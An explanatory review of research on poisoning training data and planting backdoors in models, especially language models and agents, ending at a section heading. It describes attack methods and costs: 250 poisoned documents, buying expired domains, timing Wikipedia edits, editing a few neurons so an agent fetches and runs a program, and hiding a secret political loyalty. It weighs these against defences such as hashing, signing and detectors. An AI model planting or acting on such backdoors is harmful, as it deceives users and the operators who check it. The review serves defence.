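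On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi guaranteed the classification of at least half the test images against more than 500 inserted examples. On CIFAR-10, a harder task with small colour photographs, the same guarantee held against nine. Models trained on small slices of the data make more mistakes on harder tasks, which shrinks the margins the guarantee depends on.

Large language models would have the same problem. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the number in the experiment that Banerjee and Aarne start from, a developer would need a margin of 500 votes and therefore at least 500 models. Dividing 100 trillion tokens among them would give each 200 billion, or 0.2% of the data. Training all 500 need not involve more text than training one model on everything, but each would be much weaker, and the service would have to run all of them for every answer.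 Voting also works best when there are few possible answers, and two language models rarely write the same paragraph. The developer could save money by starting all 500 from one pre-trained model and dividing up only the fine-tuning data, but the guarantee would then not cover poison in the pre-training data.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by training several of the voting models on each example. Better voting schemes may not add much more. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), the original scheme is already within a constant factor of the best possible if the paper's unproved conjecture holds and the voting models learn from as little data as possible.

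### How well poisoned data can hide a backdoor

Poisoned data can leave evidence in the trained model. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, studied this evidence in the input Hessian, which describes how sharply a model's error curves as the input changes. They developed a theory for linear regression and found similar signs of poisoning in experiments on deep networks. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) describes tests with images warped too slightly for people to notice. With one training image in a thousand poisoned, the direction of strongest curvature showed a grid pattern. The pattern disappeared once stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its data too closely, made the poison ineffective. Regularisation also reduced ordinary accuracy, but by less than it reduced the attack's success.

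Such a test can't rule out every backdoor. The signs did not appear in a consistent order as regularisation increased, and an efficient test of this kind could detect the backdoor in random Fourier features only if it could also solve the lattice problems.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more general result about attackers who can only poison training data, and who must therefore convey the secret rule for recognising triggers through the labels on their examples. These attackers can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. If training can teach the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

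Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. One secret rule checked whether the number in a particular position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models applied this rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. A second rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. The attacker's models partly memorised their training examples, but on new lists both the attacker's and the defender's models were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

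The defender needs labelled triggers, which is a serious limitation because the defender may never find an obscure one. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to be present, and the defender used an existing search method to propose likely triggers from the weights. This worked for up to eight strings, but most runs failed at ten. The search also used the exact output the backdoor produced, which a real defender may not know.

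### From a possible backdoor to a likely attack

The proofs establish that attackers could build backdoors that no efficient test anyone devises can detect, but evidence that attackers use them would have to come from incidents. Kaneko finds that every known cryptographic backdoor requires more than poisoned labels, such as control of the weights or of the randomness in training. An insider or a malicious supplier could have that control, but an outsider who publishes a few web pages is less likely to have it.

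But an attacker doesn't need mathematical proof that a backdoor is undetectable. An ordinary backdoor with an obscure trigger is enough if defenders' scanners miss it. So even if nobody ever used a cryptographic backdoor, that would be weak evidence that deployed models are free of backdoors.

Despite these proofs, comparing a model's hash with that of a trusted reference copy still exposes even these backdoors if the attacker added them after the copy was made. For backdoors planted by the supplier before delivery, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the customer could supply the random numbers for training and demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier had trained the model as agreed. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The customer must also be able to specify the training in full, and many customers hire a supplier because they can't.

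## Experiments on what it costs to poison training data

The games described earlier assume a cost for the attacker. Experiments on data poisoning can measure part of it by counting how many examples an attacker must get into the training data before a model learns the planted behaviour. The number ranges from a few dozen to hundreds of thousands, depending mostly on what the attacker wants the model to do.

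### A fixed number of documents

Researchers used to state the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe. At 0.1%, for example, an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens to poison a dataset of 260 billion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage matters.

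The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for making good use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

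The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack is not very useful, but researchers can measure it at any point in pre-training, whereas many other backdoors show up only after fine-tuning. The team gave each model 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of 50 already means the writing is noticeably worse.

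With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size, but the attack failed for all of them with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard dataset and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so diluting them twentyfold had almost no effect on the result. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or about 420,000 in total. Banerjee and Aarne assumed 287,000 in their calculation about filters, so their estimates of the attacker's work should be nearly 50% higher.

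Graphs from Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, show that poisoning had almost no effect on the two largest models until they had seen 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The effect then climbed steeply. The discovery-and-repair game leaves out this kind of threshold. A developer who happens to filter out 150 of the 250 poisoned documents has probably stopped the attack without knowing about it.

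Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second behaviour. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The main exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. When whole batches of 1,024 examples were poisoned, it took about four batches, or some 4,000 examples, to get a strong effect. Poisoned examples scattered thinly through a web-sized dataset would rarely be so concentrated in a batch.

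Souly and colleagues conclude from these results that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to put the same small number of documents. This conclusion is an extrapolation. Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical dataset of 100 trillion tokens is nearly 400 times larger than the largest one in the experiment, and Anthropic itself says it is unclear how far the trend will hold.

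### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

Poisoning a model during fine-tuning takes even fewer examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They mixed the poisoned examples with 1,000 to 100,000 clean ones, and the amount of clean data had little effect on how well the attack worked. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that didn't.

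They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. According to the curve they fitted to these results, a dataset 100 times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples. They warn that slightly different data could have produced a different curve.

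Benchmarks would not have exposed the poisoned Llama model, because it scored higher than a model fine-tuned on the same number of clean examples. The poisoned model answered 75 out of 100 easy science questions correctly, compared with 50 for the clean model and 95 for the original.

An attacker could write 90 examples in an afternoon, but getting them into somebody else's private fine-tuning data is harder. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who write such data, but note that few people have studied how practical this is.

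### Harder behaviours need far more poison

Producing gibberish and switching to German are simple responses to a fixed phrase. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) measured how much more it takes to plant a disposition. They trained open Qwen 2.5 models to encourage extreme and harmful acts when a user's views suggested that those acts would benefit one politician. The models were supposed to behave as ordinary assistants with everyone else.

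For comparison, the researchers gave the 7-billion-weight model a plain backdoor, in which one fixed sentence made the model produce another. It worked every time within 896 training examples. The loyalty needed a training file of about 60,000 conversations and still appeared in only about 70% of the test conversations where it should have.

Some of those conversations were included to keep the loyalty secret. They showed the model refusing when the politician was somebody else or when the user did not hold the relevant views. A model trained without them was just as loyal, but it revealed the loyalty in 19% of conversations about other politicians and 22% of conversations with users who did not hold those views. The rates for the model trained on the full set were 0% and 1.5%. An attacker who wants a narrow behaviour therefore has to include examples of when the model should not show it.

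Lamerton and Roger then diluted the poison with ordinary conversations until it made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data. The loyalty appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of the relevant tests, respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance. This fits the finding that the share of poison matters little. However, they held the number of exposures to poisoned examples at about 48,000 in all three runs, so the experiment can't show how few would have been enough.

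*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) provides the clearest limit on the 250-document result. It concerns backdoors in agents, which are models that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The experiment used a model with 4 billion weights, pre-trained on 100 billion tokens of text and then trained further in several stages. Its main measure was the share of prompts on which the planted behaviour appeared at least once in 32 attempts.

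| Planted behaviour | Model and stage | Amount of poison | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 600 million to 13 billion weights, pre-training | 100 documents | Failed | Souly and colleagues |
| Gibberish after a trigger | 600 million to 13 billion weights, pre-training | 250 documents | Worked at every size | Souly and colleagues |
| German after a trigger | GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning | 50 to 90 examples | Over 80% | Souly and colleagues |
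| One politician's interests | Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuning | File of about 60,000 conversations, including refusals | About 70% | Lamerton and Roger |
| Agent backdoor | 4 billion weights, pre-training | 2,500 documents | 1.4% in 32 attempts | *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* |
| Agent backdoor | 4 billion weights, pre-training | 50,000 documents | 0.8% in 32 attempts | *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* |
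| Agent backdoor | 4 billion weights, pre-training | 0.1% of the data, or roughly 500,000 documents | 20% in 32 attempts, 4% in one | *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* |

Comparing the attacks by number of documents slightly exaggerates the contrast, because the poisoned documents in the agent experiment were short, at around 200 tokens each. But 2,500 of them add up to about 500,000 tokens, a little more than the 420,000 that were enough for the gibberish attack, and they had almost no effect. About 20 times as much poison did no better, and the attack that weakly succeeded used about 240 times as much text as the gibberish attack.

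That experiment used one model, one run per setting and one way of writing the poison, so much less poison might be enough for a cleverer attacker or a larger model. Still, 250 documents seems to be enough only for the easiest kind of backdoor. The coding assistant in the invented case has to recognise a feature of a project and then write a subtle security weakness. That is closer to what the agent backdoor does than to producing gibberish, so planting it could take far more than a few web pages.

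How often a backdoor appears also depends on when the model is tested. At the highest dose, the agent backdoor appeared on 0.2% of prompts straight after pre-training and on 22.5% after the first round of fine-tuning, so a developer who tested only the pre-trained model would have seen almost no sign of it.

### Getting the documents into the dataset

Most poisoning experiments assume that the attacker's examples are already in the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out what it would have cost to put them there. The makers of large image datasets often published only a list of links and captions, and each user downloaded the images separately. Some of the linked domains had expired and were for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its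 about 408 million images, at about 0.15 cents per image.

This is more than an attacker would need. The team replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of the dataset and trained a model on the result. The poisoned images made the model misidentify a chosen picture in 60% of trials. In a second test, they made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. The team also bought some of the expired domains and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned, but they found no sign that anyone had used this attack.

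Carlini and colleagues' second attack targeted Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but AI developers train on periodic snapshots, which were taken at predictable times. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy permanently, even after volunteers correct the live page. They recommended taking the snapshot of articles in random order, or holding edits back long enough for volunteers to correct them.

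To protect against expired domains, the researchers recommended that dataset makers publish a hash of every image so users could check their downloads. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted such checks, and the researchers supplied a patch for the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the paper first came out still had no hashes. Two older datasets had hashes, but nearly all the unofficial download tools ignored them.

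Strict checking can also remove much of a dataset. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M again in August 2022, 183 million of its images had changed since its release, so a user who rejected every altered image would have lost about 45% of the dataset. Nobody seems to have tried the attack that such checking is meant to prevent. None of the changes the researchers examined appeared malicious, as many websites simply resize or replace their pictures.

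Hashes also don't stop an attacker who publishes new pages and waits for a crawler, because the original pages already contain the poison. However, the attacker can't be sure that a particular page will end up in the data. Anthropic argues that getting pages included was always the real constraint, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could add more poison by making that page longer.

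### Searching for 250 documents among a billion

Suppose a developer has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and hires people to read a random sample. If they read a fraction f of the documents, the chance of missing every poisoned one is about (1 − f)^250. For a 95% chance of reading at least one, f must be about 1.2%, or about 12 million documents. At a minute each, that is more than 100 years of work for one person, assuming the reviewers recognise every poisoned document they read. If they recognise only half, they have to read about 24 million.

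If the dataset grows to 10 billion documents, the reviewers have to read 120 million, while the attacker still writes 250. This is probably the clearest case of a larger dataset adding work only for the defender.

By the same arithmetic, sampling finds poison more easily when an attack needs a lot of it. If a billion documents included half a million poisoned ones, about the number in the one agent experiment that had some success, reviewers would have a 95% chance of encountering one after reading only 6,000 documents, which would take 100 hours. So the attacks that are hardest to find by sampling are also the crudest. But reviewers would have to recognise the poison, and a subtle flaw in a page of code is much harder to spot than a page of gibberish.

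Software can do the first reading. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate 100 random conversations from each of their three diluted datasets on a five-point scale of concern. In the three datasets, respectively, the conversations with the top rating included five poisoned ones out of seven, three out of five, and one out of three. The researchers call this screening a primary line of defence, and it plainly works at those concentrations.

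The monitor works much less well when poison is rare. Across the three samples, it gave its top rating to nine of an expected 22 poisoned conversations and to six of about 280 harmless ones. These numbers are very small, but taken at face value they mean the monitor catches about 40% of the poison and raises a false alarm on about 2% of everything else. If 250 of a billion documents were poisoned, it would flag about 20 million, of which 100 would be poisoned. People would have to read around 600,000 of the flagged documents for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. That is a twentieth as many as they would have to read if they picked documents at random, but it would still take one person five or six years. Reducing false alarms would help more than catching a larger share of the poison.

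Anthropic nevertheless describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the defender decides how to inspect the data and the finished model. The developer can also keep the dataset and search it again years later with better tools. Only the first poisoned document may be hard to find, because a reviewer who notices a strange trigger phrase in it can search for that phrase and find the rest in minutes. An attacker can make that search harder by using a topic or a situation as the trigger instead of a phrase, but such a backdoor may also take more poisoned documents to plant.

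### What raises the attacker's cost

A developer can remove poison without identifying each poisoned example, by using an automatic filter that throws out anything suspicious. Whether the attack still works depends on how many poisoned examples remain. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) describes a filter for recordings of spoken commands. It removed over 98% of the poison in most tests and never more than 8% of the clean data. But when a filter removed 99% of the poison and left 54 poisoned recordings, the attack could still work, because a few dozen were enough to make its success rate jump.

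Losing 8% of the clean data might be acceptable for a set of voice commands, but for a language model trained on 100 trillion tokens, it would mean discarding 8 trillion. Banerjee and Aarne say this is why many filters with good detection rates in controlled tests become impractical at scale.

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether filters would catch their poisoned documents. Deduplication, the routine removal of repeated text, would probably have missed them, because each document combined a different piece of ordinary text with different gibberish. Deduplication mainly stops an attacker from copying one page 250 times, and varying the pages is easy. A filter that rejects incoherent text would probably have caught most of the documents. It would be less help against more serious attacks, such as teaching a model to write insecure code, because the poison for those doesn't have to look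 incoherent.

Filters also force attackers to make each poisoned example less extreme. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied the trade-off between damage and stealth in models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan or the price of a house. Their attack can be tuned anywhere from maximum damage to maximum stealth. When they tuned it towards stealth, the same number of poisoned points did less damage to an undefended model. They argue that a stealthy attacker therefore needs more points to reach the same goal, although they didn't measure how many more.

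Adding the extra points may take an attacker little effort. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues give the example of sensors from a single supplier, where an attacker can use the same flaw to get into all of them. The stealthy attacks also got past most existing defences. These defences look for points that fit the model badly, and once the poison had shifted the model, some of them removed good data and kept the bad. In many tests, the defended model ended up less accurate than one with no defence. The team's own defence held up better, mainly when more than a fifth of the data was poisoned. These results come from linear models and small neural networks, with far higher shares of poison than anyone could get into a web crawl. They support the direction of the effect for language models but are little guide to its size.

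A developer's training choices can also make poisoning harder. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) one-sixteenth as large, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Poison at the end was ineffective if the learning rate shrank towards zero over the run, as it does in many training schedules. Developers could therefore train on their least trusted data first, though this would limit their freedom to order the data for quality.

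Clean training was less reliable at removing backdoors planted during pre-training. The German-switching backdoor in Pythia started at nearly 100% success and faded slowly over at least 1,700 steps of clean training, or about 3.6 billion tokens. How fast it faded depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but the researchers had too few cases to explain why. In one run, the model had sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon corrected this, which helped the attacker by making the remaining backdoor harder to discover by accident. Further training can also lower accuracy by itself, as *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) found in image models that had never effectively been poisoned.

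Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues taught their poisoned models to answer in English even when a question was in German. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in Pythia. The developer in this test knew which behaviour to train against, though not the trigger. Developers have a similar advantage against a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because they already train models to refuse those, but not against a behaviour that nobody has thought to look for.

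## Experiments on editing weights and on checking that weights are unchanged

An attacker who can write to a model's finished weights can change them directly and test the result before anyone uses it, whereas one who poisons training data can't be sure of the result. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that a very small change to the weights can be enough. However, a defender who can compare the weights with a trusted reference copy can detect a change of any size.

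### Seven neurons in an eight-billion-weight model

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lazarus, a way to plant a backdoor in an agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, which are small units of the network with several thousand weights each. Many neurons are dormant, meaning that switching them off barely changes the model's output, so an attacker can reuse them without much harm to the model's ordinary performance.

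The smallest model in the study was Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an open NVIDIA model that operates a computer's command line. The researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. If the model has the usual dimensions for its size, that is roughly 85,000 of its eight billion weights, or about one in 100,000.

The attacker needs permission to change the stored weights and only modest computing power, but no access to the training data or the software around the model. A compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide that permission, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). An outsider could also publish an altered copy of an open model and wait for people to download it. In a 2023 demonstration mentioned by Zeng and colleagues, the firm Mithril Security edited a model to state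 a chosen falsehood and uploaded it to the public hub Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

Zeng and colleagues tested Lazarus by fitting the edit to 23 recorded agent sessions, seven of them with the trigger. They tried it on about 1,000 new recordings with the trigger and 2,100 without. The edited model predicted the whole planted command, which harmlessly prints a line of text, in at least 98.8% of the recordings with the trigger and in none of those without it. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, was harder to alter. The edit succeeded 51% of the time with the same number of examples and 84% with about 2,400.

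These figures come from replayed recordings, and the researchers say that tests with agents acting freely would help show whether complete attacks succeed as often. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a live demonstration in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher on the team, changed ten neurons in the Nemotron model and set it to repair a web server. The model worked normally for three turns. When the server then returned a common error message, the model issued a command to download and run an outside program. The number of edited neurons limits the length of the planted command, but a short command is enough to fetch a program of any length.

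The command also has to match the format that the agent's software expects. The researchers fitted a single edit of the Qwen model to several formats. The edited model produced exactly the right action in 75% of tests with one agent program, 26% with another and 40% with a third, whose format was not used in the fitting. An attacker who doesn't know which software the victims use should therefore expect many failures.

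Ordinary benchmarks would probably not have exposed the edit. Two edited versions of the Qwen model each completed 37 of 88 command-line tasks, compared with 41 for the original. Each model had one attempt per task, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

In February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, came up with the central idea of using dormant neurons for the backdoor. Papailiopoulos had asked it to investigate whether someone could plant a backdoor without retraining a model. The researchers then spent months formalising the method, trying it on other models and developing defences. An attacker could ask the same question, and Zeng and colleagues think that coding assistants lower the practical barriers to such attacks. As of November 2026, Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

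### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker who can't write to the stored file may still be able to alter the copy in a computer's memory. Rowhammer is a weakness of memory chips that lets a program flip bits by reading neighbouring rows of cells so rapidly that charge leaks from the row holding those bits. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, presented what they described as the first complete backdoor attack of this kind on real hardware.

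*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presented an attack that flips only one bit, while other designs from that period needed tens or hundreds. The altered image classifiers gave the attacker's answer for an average of 99.6% of pictures containing the trigger, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points. The attacker needs a copy of the weights, about 1,000 ordinary images and a program running on the same machine as the victim's model. Choosing the bit and the trigger took between 24 minutes and three days, depending on the model. These classifiers stored each weight as a 32-bit number. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* later presented a one-bit attack on compressed models.

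Flipping a single chosen bit takes more work than it might seem. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, point out that only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, that their positions differ even between identical chips from one manufacturer, and that hammering also flips bits the attacker didn't want to change. They argue that earlier studies typically report a favourable result on a single device. Their own attack starts from a map of the victim's memory chip and accounts for every expected flip. It succeeded on close to 90% of triggered images across three chips, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 83%. The attacker therefore mainly needs time on the particular machine that will run the victim's model, which is easier to get if the service stays on the same hardware for months.

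Large models usually run on graphics processors, which have a different kind of memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They could flip eight bits in the parts of its memory they tested, and one flip was enough to cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%. This sabotages the model rather than planting a backdoor, so users would soon notice it. The attacker also has to share the card with the victim, and the card's error correction has to be off. Error correction stores extra bits so that the memory can repair small faults, but it takes up memory and can slow the card down, and some cloud providers let customers disable it.

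| Study | What the attacker changed | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Seven neurons in a language model | Permission to change the stored weights | Planted command in at least 98.8% of triggered recordings |
| Li and colleagues | One bit in an image classifier | Copy of the weights; program on the same machine | Backdoor, 99.6% success on average |
| Roy and colleagues | All the bits that flip in chosen areas of memory | The same, plus a map of that memory chip | Backdoor, close to 90% on three chips |
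| Lin and colleagues | One bit in an image classifier | Shared graphics card with error correction off | Accuracy down 56% to 80% |

The hardware results don't carry over directly to language models. An attack on a classifier has to change only one label, which is a much smaller change than making a language model write a working command. Lazarus altered tens of thousands of weights to produce such a command.

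### The cost of checking a file

A cryptographic hash changes if a single bit of the file changes, so it detects a seven-neuron edit as reliably as a complete replacement. Most of the time needed for the check is spent reading the file. Reading one terabyte at 2 GB per second takes 500 seconds. The Nemotron model, at two bytes per weight, would take eight seconds.

The serving software has to read the file anyway, so it can compute the hash while loading and refuse to start if the hash doesn't match. This also prevents an attacker from swapping the file between the check and the loading. If somebody edits the stored weights in March and the operator next loads them in June, the time to detect is three months, but the exposure window is zero because the altered model never answered a request.

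The operator needs to know the correct hash. If it appears on the same web page as the model, an attacker who replaces the model can also replace the hash. A digital signature ties the hash to a publisher, because nobody can produce the signature without the publisher's private key. Models often consist of many files, so Model Signing, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, lists the hash of every file and signs the list. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed records that also cover a model's earlier versions and later fine-tuning.

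Signing still seems far from universal. In November 2026, Microsoft was still developing cryptographic signatures for models on Foundry, its hosting platform, according to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Publishing signatures is also not enough, since users have to check them.

### Changes after loading

Checking the weights when they are loaded can't detect a bit that flips later. The file on disk is still correct, and only the copy in memory has changed. Roy and colleagues say that such an attack avoids any inspection before deployment and leaves no forensic traces. A restart would erase the altered copy, so investigators might never learn what had happened.

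The operator can keep checking the weights while the model runs, and a rough calculation suggests that this could be quick. A model that uses all its weights for every token has to read them all from memory each time. A checker that adds 1% to this memory traffic would read all the weights in the time the model takes to produce 100 tokens one after another, typically a few seconds. A flipped bit would go unnoticed for half that time on average. If the checker spread each pass over an hour, the extra traffic would be negligible and the average delay before detection would be 30 minutes. These figures leave out the computing time for the hashes, so the real overhead would be higher.

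Reloading the model from a verified file removes the flipped bit within minutes, but the weakness in the chip remains. Li and colleagues confirmed that the same cells were still vulnerable after a reboot. To keep the attacker from flipping the bit again, the operator also has to move the model to other hardware, turn on error correction or get the attacker's program off the machine.

Checking the weights does not detect an attacker who changes something else in memory. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, damaged models by flipping a bit in the running code instead of the weights. They reported that the attack got past all known defences, largely because those defences examine the model and not the code that runs it.

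An intruder who controls the whole server could also make the checking software report a match. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this. A processor with a built-in secret key hashes the software as it loads, and that software can then hash the weights. The processor signs the results, and someone outside the machine compares them with the expected values. A customer can use the same method to check which model a company is really running, but has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Like an ordinary hash, an attestation made at loading doesn't cover later changes in memory.

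### When the signed model is already altered

Defenders who have a trusted reference copy can detect an edit within minutes, whatever the edit does. If they compare the weights themselves instead of only the hashes, they can also see which weights changed. But these checks only work if the tampering happened after the model was signed. If an insider adds a backdoor by editing seven neurons the day before the company signs the model, it will pass every customer's check. Zeng and colleagues likewise point out that a signature shows who signed a model and whether it has changed since, but not whether it is safe. A signature could even make matters worse if customers treat it as proof of safety and skip their own tests.

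A developer can reduce this risk by signing earlier. If the training system signs each checkpoint as it saves it, and the next stage refuses any checkpoint without a valid signature, an insider can't edit the file between stages undetected. Lazarus is an edit of this kind. Signing doesn't protect against tampering within a stage, such as poisoned data, altered training code or a bit flipped in the last moments of training. Li and colleagues say such a flip would be saved permanently into the model. Signing also fails if the insider can use the signing key, which is one reason to require a second person's approval before a new model replaces the one in service.

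### Models without a reference copy

Many organisations run versions of a model that somebody has fine-tuned, merged with another model or compressed since its developer released it. Each of these changes alters the hash, so a mismatch with the original is expected and isn't evidence of tampering. Whoever made the new version can sign it, but customers then have to trust that person as well as the original developer.

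Customers can reconstruct a reference for some versions of a model. Merging and compression are calculations on finished weights, so someone with the original models, the same software and the exact settings can often repeat the calculation and compare the results. The simplest kind of compression rounds each weight to a nearby value, so customers need only check that no weight has moved further than rounding allows. Neither check would expose the attack that Batzolis and colleagues mention, in which the original model looks harmless and compressing it correctly brings out the misbehaviour.

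Fine-tuning is harder to repeat because it depends on data that is often private, and small differences in hardware can change the result. If the fine-tuner distributes the added weights separately as an adapter, the customer can still verify the original model with a hash, and only the adapter remains in doubt.

When the fine-tuner has changed the model itself, the customer can check where the weights changed. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft's security staff recommend comparing every checkpoint with its stated base model, because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly while implanted neurons appear as large changes in a few places. This comparison should work well against Lazarus, but it would probably do little against an attacker who plants the behaviour by fine-tuning, as Lamerton and Roger did to give a model a secret loyalty, because those changes would be broad too.

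If the original is unknown or unavailable, the customer has to rely on scanners that check the model alone for signs of tampering, such as the one based on Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). Zeng and colleagues' detector caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones. At that rate, scanning a hub with 100,000 clean models would produce almost 10,000 false alarms. All the edited models were also made with Lazarus from the same three originals. Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's security chief, objects in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner can reliably detect an attacker who designs around it. Papailiopoulos himself told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparing a model with the original weights.

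## Experiments on finding a planted behaviour in a trained model

Researchers test how well defenders can detect tampering without a clean original to compare against by planting a backdoor or a hidden goal in a model and asking a detector, or a person, to find it. Detectors do well on simple backdoors with a fixed trigger and much worse on subtler ones. An attacker who can run the same detector has a good chance of getting past it.

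### The TrojAI programme

In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a programme called TrojAI to develop detectors for backdoors, which it calls trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, says that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from vendors or public hubs and never see the training data.

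The testers scored each detector on sequestered models, which the teams building the detectors couldn't examine. A test on the models used to develop a detector wouldn't show whether it had learned those models' peculiarities instead of the signs of tampering. IARPA also released datasets and ran a public leaderboard through NIST so outside researchers could take part.

One of the teams' two main approaches was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the defender has a reference set to compare with. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are hard to find among the other weights. The Lazarus edit, for example, changed only about one weight in 100,000.

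Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model's behaviour. Suppose an image classifier has ten categories. For each one, the detector searches for the smallest change that makes the model put almost any picture in that category. If nine categories require changes that cover much of the picture, but a small patch in one corner is enough for the tenth, the patch is probably a trigger. This search takes far more computing than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger.

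A detector that worked on one type of model often failed on another. Moving from images to language took the teams a lot of new work, even when they kept the same basic idea. In an image, a detector can adjust a patch gradually and watch how the output changes. Text can't be adjusted gradually because it comes in whole tokens, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token triggers. A language model also has no short list of categories to try. Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible inputs, together with triggers based on abstract concepts or conversational context, makes traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models.

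The programme also found that models can develop backdoors that nobody planted, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. If most of the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Adding grass to a picture could then change the answer much as a planted trigger would. Trigger inversion looks for such shortcuts, so it can flag a model that nobody has tampered with. The alarm isn't entirely false, since an attacker could exploit the shortcut too, but it may lead investigators to look for tampering that didn't happen.

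### Microsoft's scanner for language models

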